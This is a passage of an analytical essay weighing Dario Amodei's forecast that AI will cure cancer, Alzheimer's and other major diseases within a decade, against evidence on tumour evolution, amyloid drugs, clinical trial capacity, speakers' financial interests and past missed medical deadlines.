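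If 70% of Vertex's drugs get from Phase 1 to approval, two candidates would give a 91% chance of at least one success. If 70% is instead the success rate for single trials, a drug that has to pass three trials would have about a 34% chance, and Vertex would need six candidates for a roughly 91% chance of at least one success. Either way, Vertex would need far fewer than the 28 candidates required at an 8% success rate.

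Leiden credits Vertex's rule of working only on confirmed targets. Many rare diseases come from a single faulty gene, and drugs for rare diseases have a smaller advantage of the same kind. According to Nuijten and van Gelder, 17% of these drugs get from Phase 1 to approval, and they differ most from other drugs in Phase 2, where a wrong target usually becomes apparent.

Part of Vertex's record comes from repeated success against cystic fibrosis. Once its first drug for the disease had worked, the next ones were much less risky because they act on the same protein. Vertex sensibly turns down every project without a confirmed target, but a company that followed the same rule would have to avoid most of Alzheimer's disease and mental illness until someone found better targets. AI could help a lot with finding them, but a target confirmed in 2030 would leave a company only six years to find a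 drug and test it.

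## Why cancer and Alzheimer's disease resist a single cure

Even a confirmed target may be only one of many needed to treat a disease. Marcus was making this point when he objected that "Cancer is more than one thing", and Soriot presumably meant the same when he called disease and biology complex, in a remark reported by 东方财富网. Neither man explained why variety would stop an AI from finding cures if it could work on every variety at once. The answer depends on what varies, which differs between cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

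### How cancers differ from one another

Doctors recognise more than 200 kinds of cancer, usually named after the organ or type of cell where they start. In all of them, cells divide when they should not and can invade other tissue. Patients' outlook ranges from excellent to very poor, as these American figures from CancerNetwork's *Report finds seventy percent 5 year survival rate for all cancers combined* show.

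| Cancer | Five-year survival |
|---|---|
| Thyroid | 98% |
| Prostate | 98% |
| Melanoma | 95% |
| Lung | 28% |
| Liver | 22% |
| Oesophagus | 22% |

The five-year survival rate for pancreatic cancer is about 13%, far lower than for thyroid cancer. Some of the gap comes from how doctors find each cancer. Neck scans pick up many small thyroid tumours that would never have harmed anyone, whereas pancreatic cancer seldom causes symptoms until it has spread.

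Hard-to-treat cancers are becoming less deadly. Five-year survival has risen from 7% to 22% for liver cancer and from 15% to 28% for lung cancer, according to FOX 13's *Cancer mortality rate in US hits new low*. For all cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body by diagnosis, it has risen from 17% to 35% since the mid-1990s (American Cancer Society, 2026).

FOX 13 also reports that the overall American death rate from cancer fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023. That is about 1.3% a year, and the recent pace is around 1.5%, so the 2% on which Amodei based his hopes for this century was slightly too high. The trend varies widely between cancers. Among American men, *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* finds that the death rate from lung cancer fell by 4.4% a year between 2012 and 2024, nearly twice as fast as in the previous 13 years, while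 the yearly fall for bowel cancer slowed from 2.7% to 1.2%.

Death rates or incidence are rising for some cancers. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* projects that the death rate from bowel cancer among British men aged 25 to 49 will be 27% higher this year than in 2019–2021, although deaths from all cancers combined are falling in that age group in each of the 15 countries it covers. Lara and Hershman (2026) point out in *Cancer statistics, 2026* that breast cancer is becoming more common in the United States, especially in women under 50.

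Cancers that share a mutation can still need different treatment. About half of melanomas have a particular fault in a gene called BRAF, and the pill vemurafenib, which blocks the faulty protein, shrinks roughly half of those tumours. Some bowel cancers have the same fault, but when doctors gave vemurafenib to 21 patients with such cancers, only one patient's tumours shrank. Bowel cancer cells respond to the drug by switching on another growth signal, which melanoma cells mostly lack. Doctors now give bowel cancer patients a second drug to block that signal, which works considerably better, but they had to treat people to discover that the two cancers respond differently.

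A single drug can also work against cancers in many organs. Fewer than 1% of solid tumours contain a fusion of an NTRK gene with another gene, but these tumours occur in many organs, and the drug larotrectinib works against most of them. In the first trials it shrank the tumours of about three-quarters of 55 patients, who had 17 different kinds of cancer. US regulators approved it in 2018 for any solid tumour with the fusion. The "more than 200 cancers" may therefore not need a separate cure each. But researchers can't tell from a cancer's name, or even its mutations, which drugs that work against other cancers will also work against it.

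### How one tumour becomes several

Lung cancer may vary more than the single diagnosis suggests, both between patients and between cancer cells in the same patient. The best evidence comes from TRACERx, a British project that follows lung tumours as they evolve. In *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*, Frankell, Dietzen and colleagues (2023) analysed the first 421 patients, all of whom had operable tumours. They sequenced the genes in 1,644 samples, taken from several places in most of the tumours.

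A mutation found in every sample of a tumour must have appeared early, before the tumour's cells diverged, while one found in only some samples came later. The researchers used this to draw a family tree for each of 401 tumours, with the shared mutations on the trunk and the later ones on the branches. They focused on driver mutations, which help a cancer grow. An average tumour had 4.2 drivers on the trunk and 2.8 on the branches, so a drug aimed at a randomly chosen driver would have had a 40% chance of missing part of the tumour.

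In adenocarcinoma, the most common form of lung cancer, 22 of 40 well-known cancer genes showed signs that later mutations were helping cells to outgrow their neighbours. Patients whose tumours contained a large, recently expanded branch of related cells relapsed or died sooner after surgery.

Three of the 421 patients had what looked like a single tumour but was two or three separate cancers that had grown into each other. In each case, at least one of the cancers but not all of them had the KRAS G12C mutation, which drugs such as adagrasib target. A doctor who tested only one sample might have prescribed the right drug for one cancer and left another untreated. Among smokers and former smokers, 8% of the adenocarcinomas showed no genetic trace of tobacco damage and resembled the cancers of people who had never smoked.

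Doctors normally test one or a few small samples of a tumour, which makes the tumour look more uniform than it is. *The Emerging Importance of Tumor Genomics in Operable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that in the first 100 TRACERx patients, 76% of the mutations found in only part of a tumour would have appeared to be throughout the tumour if researchers had sampled only one place.

All the cells in a tumour share its earliest mutations, so a drug against one of these could in principle reach every cell. But many of these mutations disable a gene that normally restrains growth, such as TP53, the gene that cancers damage most often. Chemists are good at blocking an overactive protein but much worse at restoring a missing one. An AI that solved this problem would help patients with many cancers. A few companies are already running trials of drugs that repair one mutant form of the TP53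 protein.

### Why tumours come back

A drug that kills nearly all of a tumour's cells may still fail, because the survivors pass on whatever protected them. Some cells may be resistant before treatment begins. A tumour a little over a centimetre across can contain a billion cells. If one in ten million has a mutation that makes it resistant to the drug, about 100 cells will survive and can grow into a resistant tumour.

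Using two drugs at once makes resistance much less likely. If resistance to each drug needs a different mutation, and each mutation occurs in one cell in ten million, only one cell in 100 trillion will resist both. A tumour of a billion cells then has a one in 100,000 chance of containing such a cell. In a patient with widespread cancer, who might have a trillion tumour cells, the chance is one in 100. This is largely why doctors treat childhood leukaemia and HIV with combinations of drugs.

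The calculation is too optimistic for most cancers. Some cells use one protein to pump several drugs back out, or stop dividing until treatment ends, so a single change can defeat both drugs. Patients can also tolerate only a limited number of toxic drugs together.

Lung cancers with a mutation in the EGFR gene show how tumours become resistant to treatment. The first pills against the faulty protein shrank most of these tumours, but they usually grew back within about a year. In more than half of the patients, the returning cancer had acquired a second mutation that kept the pill from working. Chemists designed osimertinib to overcome that mutation, and US regulators approved it in 2015. As a first treatment, it controls the disease for a median of about 19 months, compared with 10 for the older pills. Most tumours then become resistant to osimertinib too, through further changes, some of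 which don't involve EGFR.

Imatinib does so much better against chronic myeloid leukaemia because nearly every cancer cell in the early stage depends on the same fused gene, and few have other mutations that can drive their growth. By the late stage, the cells have accumulated more mutations and the pill often stops working.

AI could help a good deal here by predicting a tumour's likely escape routes from thousands of earlier patients and choosing a combination that blocks them in advance. But researchers would still have to give those combinations to patients and sample the tumours that return, because a tumour may not take the route that a model rates most likely.

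### What goes wrong in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's is hard to cure because several kinds of damage usually occur together and doctors see patients very late in the disease. It doesn't mutate to escape a drug, as cancer can.

Two proteins define Alzheimer's disease, amyloid and tau. Fragments of amyloid clump together between nerve cells. Tau normally steadies a nerve cell's internal scaffolding, but in Alzheimer's it comes loose and forms tangles inside the cell. Amyloid usually spreads widely first, but memory loss follows the spread of tau much more closely than the spread of amyloid.

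The best evidence that amyloid starts the process is genetic. Some families have mutations that make the brain produce more amyloid, or a stickier form of it, and people who inherit them typically develop Alzheimer's in their thirties, forties or fifties. A rare mutation found in Iceland reduces amyloid production and protects people from the disease in old age. Yet roughly a quarter of people in their seventies with normal memories have amyloid in their brains, and many will die of something else before they have any symptoms. Amyloid is probably necessary for Alzheimer's disease but not enough to cause dementia by itself.

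Most older patients with Alzheimer's disease also have other kinds of brain damage. Researchers at Rush University in Chicago examined the brains of 1,079 older people who had taken memory tests every year until they died. About two-thirds had the changes of Alzheimer's disease, but only 9% had those changes alone. The others with Alzheimer's changes also had damage from small strokes, clumps of other proteins, or both. Of all the brains, 78% had at least two kinds of damage, and the researchers counted more than 230 different combinations. In people with Alzheimer's changes, those changes accounted for only about half of the lost memory and thinking on average.

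Doctors could treat all 230 combinations with eight or ten good drugs, one for each common kind of damage, but they would first have to find out which kinds a patient had. Scans and blood tests can detect amyloid and tau, but there is no established test in living people for TDP-43, a protein that is another common cause. Even if a perfect drug against amyloid ended Alzheimer's as biologists define it, many old people would still have dementia from other kinds of damage, and their families might not notice a difference.

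### Drugs that clear amyloid

Two antibodies given by infusion, lecanemab (from Eisai and Biogen) and donanemab (from Eli Lilly), now remove amyloid very effectively, so doctors can see how removing it affects patients. The developers tested each drug in a large randomised trial of people with early symptoms and amyloid in their brains. The table uses a scale on which doctors rate memory and daily life from 0 (no impairment) to 18.

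| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug group | 13% | 24% |

If the decline was steady, either drug had delayed it by about five months compared with placebo by the end of the trial. Many doctors think a patient or family would notice only a difference of at least one point. The swelling usually causes no symptoms, but the drugs can also cause bleeding in the brain, and a few patients have died. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Alzheimer's Drugs Deserve a Second Opinion* (2026) argues for a more favorable view but acknowledges that many American health plans, policymakers and doctors have thought for five years that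 these drugs don't really work.

Drugs that clear amyloid do work against Alzheimer's, though only a little. This is an advance after decades in which every drug aimed at the cause of the disease failed, but it is also a reason to doubt that a confirmed target will lead quickly to a cure. By the end of the donanemab trial, about three-quarters of the patients on the drug had so little amyloid left that a scan would count as normal, yet their memories kept getting worse.

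Perhaps the treatment came too late, after tau had become the main driver of the disease, or perhaps the other kinds of damage continued regardless. The donanemab trial provides some support for the first explanation. On the trial's main scale, the drug slowed decline by 35% in patients with low or medium tau levels, and by 22% when patients with high levels were included.

Semaglutide may also have been given too late. In the two failed trials, whose results Novo Nordisk announced in November 2025, people who already had early symptoms of Alzheimer's took it as a daily pill for two years. The results suggest that the drug doesn't work at that stage, but taking it in middle age might still prevent some cases.

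### Why prevention is easier than a late cure

A patient with memory loss from Alzheimer's has already lost many nerve cells. In 1996, scientists in Boston counted the cells in a small region that passes information to and from the brain's main memory centre. The worst affected layer had about 60% fewer cells in people who had died with very mild Alzheimer's than in healthy people of similar age, and about 90% fewer in severe cases.

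Adults grow few new nerve cells, if any, in these regions. Surgeons have put lab-grown nerve cells into the brains of a few people with Parkinson's disease, and the cells survived and made dopamine, the chemical those patients lack. Replacing cells in Alzheimer's would be much harder. Each lost cell had thousands of connections to particular other cells, and memories depend on the pattern of those connections. A new cell could help someone form new memories, but nobody has a record of the old connections that could be used to restore lost ones. Prevention only has to keep the existing cells alive. Amodei made the same distinction between prevention and restoration in *Machines of Loving Grace*, though not in the video.

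Prevention trials have had mixed results so far. Solanezumab failed in healthy volunteers, but the trial was a weak test of the idea because the drug did not clear the clumps of amyloid, which kept building up. Researchers in St Louis have more encouraging results from people with inherited Alzheimer's. Among the 22 people who took an amyloid-clearing antibody for the longest, about eight years on average, the drug seemed to halve the risk of developing symptoms. The group was tiny, and the researchers had to compare it with untreated people from other studies instead of a placebo group.

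Better trials are under way. One, called AHEAD, is giving lecanemab or a placebo to about 1,400 people who have amyloid but no symptoms. It finished enrolling in late 2024 and follows each person for four years, so the last volunteers will finish around the end of 2028. Lilly planned to run its trial of donanemab in about 2,200 similar people until 2027. If lecanemab succeeds in AHEAD and regulators act quickly, doctors could prescribe it to people without symptoms by about 2030. Blood tests for Alzheimer's, the first of which US regulators cleared in 2025, would make it much easier to find those who need it.

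That is just about early enough for Amodei's deadline, since new cases would have to nearly stop by 2030. But the drug would have to prevent almost every case, and it slowed the disease by only 27% in people who already had symptoms. Millions of people would also need infusions and regular brain scans, starting years before they felt ill.

Cheaper prevention may already exist. In 2013 Wales offered a shingles vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933, but anyone born earlier was permanently ineligible. People born a week apart on either side of that date should otherwise be alike, so the rule worked almost like a randomised trial. Over the next seven years, those who received the vaccine were about 20% less likely to be diagnosed with dementia, though nobody is sure why. In 2024 an expert commission convened by the *Lancet* estimated that 45% of dementia cases are linked to 14 risk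 factors that people could in principle change, including deafness, high blood pressure and smoking. Even if every country eliminated all 14, more than half of cases would remain.

### One method for many diseases

The best reply to Marcus is that a single method may be able to produce the many treatments a varied disease might need. The most advanced example is intismeran, Moderna and Merck's personalised melanoma vaccine.

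Once the software has picked a patient's mutations, the company makes a strand of mRNA with the code for all of them. It uses the same production process to make a different vaccine for each patient. After the injection, the patient's cells use the mRNA to make harmless fragments of the mutated proteins, and immune cells learn from these fragments what to attack. The patient also takes Keytruda, which removes a natural brake on those immune cells.

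In the Phase 3 trial, 1,137 people whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery received Keytruda with either the vaccine or a placebo. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70% of the placebo group. Out of every 100 patients given the vaccine, about 12 avoided a relapse or death in that time because of it, 70 would have done so with Keytruda alone, and 18 relapsed or died anyway. Serious side effects were about equally common in both groups.

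The vaccine made no difference in the first six months, while patients were still having their injections. After that it cut the risk by 58%, according to Merck (2026). This figure leaves out everyone who relapsed during those six months, so 42% is the better guide to what a new patient can expect. It is too early to tell whether the vaccinated patients will live longer.

This is probably the best evidence so far that cancer's variety can be overcome. One trial tested hundreds of different vaccines at once, and regulators will not ask for a separate trial of each. Using up to 34 targets also makes it harder for a tumour to escape by losing one of them. But the TRACERx results suggest that if the company chooses its targets from a single sample, some of them may be missing from other parts of the tumour.

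Melanoma is also an unusually favourable case. Sunlight causes many mutations in skin cells, which gives the software plenty to choose from, and after surgery the immune system has few cancer cells left to kill. Steinzor notes that analysts at one bank warned against assuming similar results in other cancers. Merck and Moderna are running nine mid- and late-stage trials to find out, including three Phase 3 trials in lung cancer.

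Pancreatic cancer has far fewer mutations, but when doctors in New York gave a similar vaccine to 16 patients after surgery, eight developed immune cells against their tumours. Those eight stayed free of cancer much longer than the others. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the vaccine protected them or whether patients with stronger immune systems would have done better anyway.

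Doctors have already adapted a cancer treatment that uses engineered immune cells to treat another disease. In CAR-T therapy, an added gene makes the patient's immune cells attack one chosen protein. The first approved version attacks CD19, a protein on the surface of B cells, the white blood cells that turn cancerous in the most common childhood leukaemia. In a trial of 75 children and young adults who had run out of good options, 81% went into remission within three months. German doctors later gave the same type of cells to eight people with severe lupus, a disease in which B cells help attack the patient's own body, and all eight went into remission.

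CAR-T treatment can be adapted from one B-cell disease to another because people can live without B cells. Solid tumours are harder to target because few proteins appear on every tumour cell but on no vital organ, such as the liver or lungs. In a randomised Chinese trial of 156 patients with advanced stomach cancer, CAR-T cells held the disease back for a median of 3.3 months, compared with 1.8 for standard drugs. Cancers can also evolve to escape the treatment. Many of the leukaemias that return after CAR-T have stopped making CD19, the protein it targets.

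### What happens when AI works on every subtype at once

Amodei imagines many copies of a powerful AI, and a thousand of them could work on each of a thousand subtypes of cancer. Even if they quickly designed a promising drug for every subtype, companies would still need patients with that subtype to test it.

*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects about 2.1 million new cancer cases in the United States this year. About 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial, which would be roughly 148,000 people. The table divides them equally among the subtypes and shows how long recruiting for one trial of one drug would take. It uses the earlier formula for trial size and assumes that half of the participants relapse or die before the trial ends.

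| Number of subtypes | Trial volunteers per subtype each year | Recruitment for a drug that halves the risk | Recruitment for a drug that cuts it by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 740 | 3 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 148 | 14 months | 4½ years |
| 10,000 | 15 | 12 years | 45 years |

Real subtypes vary enormously in size, so the common ones would do better than the table shows and the rare ones far worse. Trials in different subtypes can run at the same time because they need different patients, but drugs for the same subtype compete for the same volunteers. At today's success rate for cancer drugs, most first attempts would fail, so most subtypes would need trials of more than one drug. Dividing cancer into narrower subtypes makes each drug a better fit for its patients but leaves fewer patients to test it on.

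Much of this shortage comes from how hospitals organise trials, which people could change. If 70% of American patients joined trials instead of 7%, recruiting for a strong drug in one of 10,000 subtypes would take 14 months instead of 12 years. Recruiting in the rest of the world, which has about nine times as many new cases, would shorten the wait further. AI could match patients to trials on the day of their diagnosis. Trials of very effective drugs also need fewer volunteers, as larotrectinib's did.

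Regulators can reduce the burden further by testing a method instead of each product, as with the melanoma vaccine. In November 2025 the heads of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed something similar for made-to-order gene treatments. If a company showed that its method had helped several patients in a row, each with a different mutation, the agency could approve the method for others. The proposal was meant for diseases with a known genetic cause, which excludes nearly all Alzheimer's and most cancer.

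Parallel work therefore removes part of the difficulty and shifts the rest to the trials. Marcus's objection is weaker than it looks for cancers where one method can serve thousands of patients with different mutations. It applies fully where each subtype needs its own drug, especially if researchers don't yet have a method that works on any of them. Parallel work helps less in Alzheimer's because every prevention trial needs the same few thousand older volunteers who have amyloid but no symptoms, and volunteers stay in each trial for years.

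### Heart disease and mental illness

Heart disease is the most plausible of Amodei's four predicted cures. Most heart attacks result from the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, and doctors know the main causes of this process and can measure them cheaply. Lilly now owns a treatment that edits the PCSK9 gene in the liver. In an early trial, a single infusion at the highest dose lowered harmful cholesterol by about half, and if the effect lasts, patients would not have to remember a daily pill. Lauterbach's list of diseases that AI could not cure in ten years included the other three but not heart disease, at least in Constantin's report. But progress has slowed. According to *Trends in Mortality*, the death rate among American men from blocked heart arteries fell by 4.4% a year between 1999 and 2011 but by only 2% a year from 2012 to 2024. "Heart disease" also includes failing heart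 muscle, faulty rhythms and birth defects, which lower cholesterol will not cure.

Critics were harshest about mental illness. Marcus called the idea of curing it that quickly "absolute fantasy", and Alheli Picazo, whose post he reproduces, objected "That's not how mental illness works". Neither went into detail, but there is evidence to support them. Psychiatric News' *Let’s End the Destructive Habit of Doubting Psychiatric Illness*, which defends psychiatry, concedes that researchers have failed completely to show clear physical damage in the brain for any major mental illness except dementia. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of amyloid to clear or a tumour to shrink. Genetic studies of schizophrenia have found nearly 300 places in the genome that affect the risk, almost all of them very slightly. Each diagnosis may also cover several disorders. A diagnosis of major depression requires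 five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Depression can also be brought on by grief, poverty and violence, which drugs cannot remove.

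## Interests and past predictions on both sides

Amodei gave no evidence in the video when he predicted a quick cure for mental illness, and Marcus and Picazo gave none when they dismissed the idea. Most people who saw the exchange had to decide whom to trust, and many considered what each speaker stood to gain.

Someone with a strong motive to make a claim might make it whether or not it is true, so their word is weaker evidence for it, though the motive doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a listener gives the prediction a 5% chance before hearing Amodei, and thinks he would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing him should multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to about 7%. If a scientist with nothing to gain might make the same prediction 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, hearing it from her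 would raise the chance from 5% to about 34%. Likewise, if a drug executive would scoff in either case, his scoffing should hardly lower anyone's estimate.

These numbers are invented. A speaker's interests matter only when listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement. They matter for Amodei's "less than a decade" and Narasimhan's 5%, because nobody can look up the reasoning behind either figure, but not for how long trials take, which anyone can look up.

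### What Amodei stood to gain

Eight days after the video, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had first announced. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares and existing shareholders sold the rest. At that price, the sale raised $81 billion, of which roughly $79 billion went to Anthropic. The company needs the money because it is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has agreed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years.

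The few seconds spent on disease probably sold few shares directly. But Ortutay lists growing public hostility to AI among the worries about the sale, and promising to end cancer is an obvious way to counter that hostility.

On 15 August, Amodei admitted that AI companies, including his own, had yet to keep their big promises, and he called this the fairest complaint against them. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, also cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Amodei's proposed remedy was "actually curing cancer". An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly produce advances and people still distrust them.

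He deserves credit for the admission because Anthropic was then expected to go public within weeks, at a value its backers put at $2 trillion. But the admission also makes the video harder to excuse, because he already knew that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and he used such talk to sell shares three months later.

But Amodei had expressed most of the same hopes, with many more qualifications, in *Machines of Loving Grace* two years before the offering. He warned then that everything in the essay could be wrong. Anthropic was already raising money from private investors, and he would be unlikely to include that warning if he only wanted to impress them. His interest in the sale may explain why he changed "could" to "will", but it doesn't explain why he believes AI will transform medicine.

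### What Anthropic has bought

A company's spending is often better evidence of what it believes than its public statements. Besides buying Coefficient Bio, Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine in July for an undisclosed price. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes a company whose only full-time employee, founder Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He was developing treatments for two rare muscular dystrophies. In the more advanced programme, four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group, and the treated mice had about twice the grip strength of the untreated ones.

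In *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, Udinmwen (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that it can best find the bottlenecks in drug development by working on real drugs. That reason is sensible and suggests that the company takes the biology seriously. However, the roughly $400 million in shares that Anthropic paid for Coefficient is small by its standards. It expects to spend about 175 times as much, $70 billion, on computing in the next 12 months.

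The company's own timetable is also more cautious than its chief executive's prediction. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！* that Mithril's drug could be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. At the usual pace, regulators would approve it between mid-2035 and the end of 2036. So one of Anthropic's first drugs, which treats none of the illnesses in Amodei's prediction, might reach patients at about the time he expects four of the world's most common kinds of illness to be gone.

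### The comparison with Elizabeth Holmes

Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush, and he reproduced four other people's posts making the same comparison. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that investors once valued at $9 billion. In January 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding them, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

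Holmes lied about a product that already existed, whereas Amodei made a forecast and did not suggest in the video that Claude had already cured anyone's cancer. Holmes told investors that the Theranos machine could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood, when it could run only a few of them and the company was doing most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. She also put Pfizer's logo on a report that Pfizer had not written. Patients were receiving unreliable results at the time.

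In one of the posts that Marcus collected, Charlotte Alter asked why Holmes is a fraud and Amodei is not, since in her view both use "can" to mean that something may one day be possible. But Holmes used "can" to describe tests her company was selling in pharmacies. If she had only predicted that a single drop of blood would be enough within ten years, she would have been wrong but probably would not have gone to prison.

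A forecast can still be fraudulent. Theranos told investors in 2014 that it would take in more than $100 million that year, but it took in little more than $100,000. The forecast was misleading because Elizabeth Holmes, its founder, knew facts about the business that made it absurd. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about share-offering documents that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. Congress has also protected many companies' honest forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

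None of the five critics offers evidence that Amodei doubts his own forecast or is hiding results that contradict it. Anthropic has been fairly open about its biology work and published Claude's mistakes in the vault project, whereas Theranos kept outside scientists away from its machine. Anthropic's board includes the head of one of the world's largest drug companies, while the Theranos board was known for former statesmen and generals who knew little about blood tests.

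The comparison with Theranos works better as a warning to investors. In both cases, a founder with a moving story made a medical claim to people who mostly couldn't judge it. Anthropic's investors will have to wait until 2036 to check Amodei's prediction, whereas Theranos's could have checked its claim by sending a blood sample to another laboratory.

### Drug companies use AI and may compete with it

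Drug executives have reason to play down AI. Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs now develop drugs, and people who expect cheap cures within ten years may be less willing to pay high prices until then. But the threat to established companies isn't immediate. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review observed that the tech industry has never created a successful drug company, and that such a company needs factories, regulatory staff and several thousand salespeople.

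Drug companies also have reasons to talk up AI. Shareholders like to hear that research will get cheaper, and the companies have spent heavily on AI and need to justify the spending. Chris Boshoff of Pfizer has said that AI is now an ordinary part of work there. According to Newsroom America, staff use it to draft documents and to summarise thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where Pfizer sells drugs, and the company has presented its own generative model, FLOWR. Boshoff wants to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage trials. He says AI is already helping, but "this isn't solved in a day by AI".

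Besides its supercomputer and its joint laboratory with Nvidia, Eli Lilly runs a service called TuneLab, which lets small biotechnology companies use AI models trained on years of Lilly's experiments. In return, the companies supply data that improve the models. The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026) compares the service to Apple's App Store. Particle.news' *Anthropic Adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to Board as Trust Gains Majority* also lists Lilly among the companies that work with Anthropic. Ricks' rejection of the prediction is therefore hard to explain by self-interest alone, since the prediction would have made his own investments look better and came from the head of a company that his scientists work with.

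The three drug executives in this table have motives pulling both ways, while the other speakers have an obvious motive on one side only.

| Speaker | Reason to play AI up | Reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Was selling shares; sells Claude to drug companies | None obvious |
| Hassabis | Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November | None obvious |
| Ricks | Lilly has spent heavily on AI | AI companies may become rivals |
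| Leiden | Better tools would help Vertex | His essay promotes Vertex's own way of choosing targets |
| Narasimhan | Sits on Anthropic's board; Novartis works with Isomorphic | AI companies may become rivals |
| Topol | Writes and speaks about AI in medicine | None obvious |
| Marcus | None obvious | Known for criticising AI companies |

Marcus should face the same test as Amodei. Moments before he learned of the video, he posted an essay on why he would not buy Anthropic's shares, so he had already judged the company when he heard the claim about disease. His condemnation is weak evidence against the claim for anyone who expected it regardless of the claim's merits.

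### Two doubters with ties to AI

Narasimhan's opinion deserves more weight than most because he has ties to both sides. He has run Novartis since 2018 and joined Anthropic's board this April, according to BioCentury's *Novartis’ Narasimhan joins Anthropic board* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed him, according to the company's announcement, so Amodei did not choose him. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its appointees now hold most of the board seats.

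When Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, he said the company was "setting the standard" for developing AI to benefit humanity. Anthropic praised his experience of developing more than 35 new medicines, so it can hardly claim that he doesn't understand drugs. Business Today's *Why Vas Narasimhan’s entry to Anthropic’s board matters ahead of IPO* (2026) described the appointment as a sign of how Anthropic wanted investors to see it.

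The head of Novartis is also a director of Anthropic, which gave him good reason to let the ten-year forecast stand. His job at Novartis and his seat on the board of the American drug makers' main lobbying group gave him some reason to dispute it. These motives don't fully offset each other. But if he had wanted only to protect his industry, he probably wouldn't have predicted that AI will cut drug development time by a third. *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026) presents that forecast alongside his doubts about curing cancer, and the two are consistent.

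The timing is less admirable, because the *Financial Times* published his doubts on 23 November, four days after the shares began trading. Lawyers normally tell directors to say very little while a company is selling shares, so he may have had no choice. Still, the people deciding whether to buy most needed to hear a board member disagree with Amodei about medicine, and they had already bought their shares when the article appeared.

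Topol has no drug company to protect, and he wrote a hopeful book about AI in medicine, *Deep Medicine*, in 2019. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports that he considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, who recommended one of his later books. In his reply to the clip, Topol called the ten-year cure an "unattainable objective" and added that he wished it would come true. Hassabis has made a similar prediction to Amodei's, so Topol was also contradicting a man he admires. Topol's reply contains no argument, but his doubt should still carry weight because he would have liked to believe the prediction.

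### Deadlines for cancer and Alzheimer's disease

Doctors and governments, not technology executives, set the most famous medical deadlines that were missed. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon and cancer survivor who directed the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. His goal was easier than Amodei's because he expected many people to go on living with cancer as a controllable condition.

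About 557,000 Americans died of cancer in 2003 and about 596,000 in 2015. After adjusting for population growth and aging, the death rate had fallen by about a sixth, which was real progress but far short of the goal.

Von Eschenbach also had a new technology to justify his optimism. Scientists were just finishing the Human Genome Project, which read the full sequence of human DNA. Three years earlier, when they announced a first draft, President Clinton had said it was conceivable that his generation's grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation. Sequencing the genome transformed cancer research, and drugs such as larotrectinib would not exist without it. But it took much longer than 12 years to help most patients, and many have yet to benefit.

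The US government's first national Alzheimer's plan, published in 2012, aimed to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025. By the end of that year, doctors had two antibodies that slow the decline by less than 30%, and more than 7 million Americans had the disease. Annual federal spending on research into Alzheimer's and related dementias had risen from roughly $500 million to nearly $4 billion. This seven- or eightfold increase in funding did not produce a cure on time, which should worry anyone who expects AI to produce one by increasing a different input to research. Amodei could answer that money was never the scarce input, and that Congress approved most of the increase after 2015, too late for many of the projects to finish.

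At least one ten-year deadline for ending a disease was nearly met. The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in January 1967, hoping to finish in ten years, and the last natural case came in October 1977. But health workers were delivering a vaccine about 150 years older than the organisation, so nobody had to discover one first.

### Doubts that turned out to be wrong

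Experts have also been far too pessimistic. In July 2020 Ken Frazier, then chief executive of the drug company Merck, said that people who promised a Covid vaccine by the end of that year were doing the public "a grave disservice". He pointed out that the fastest vaccine in history, Merck's own for mumps, had taken about four years. American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December that year.

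Other experts shared his pessimism. In June 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when a Covid-19 vaccine would be available to the American public. On average, their best guess was autumn 2021, and the earliest date they thought plausible was June 2021. Every American adult was eligible for a vaccine by 19 April 2021.

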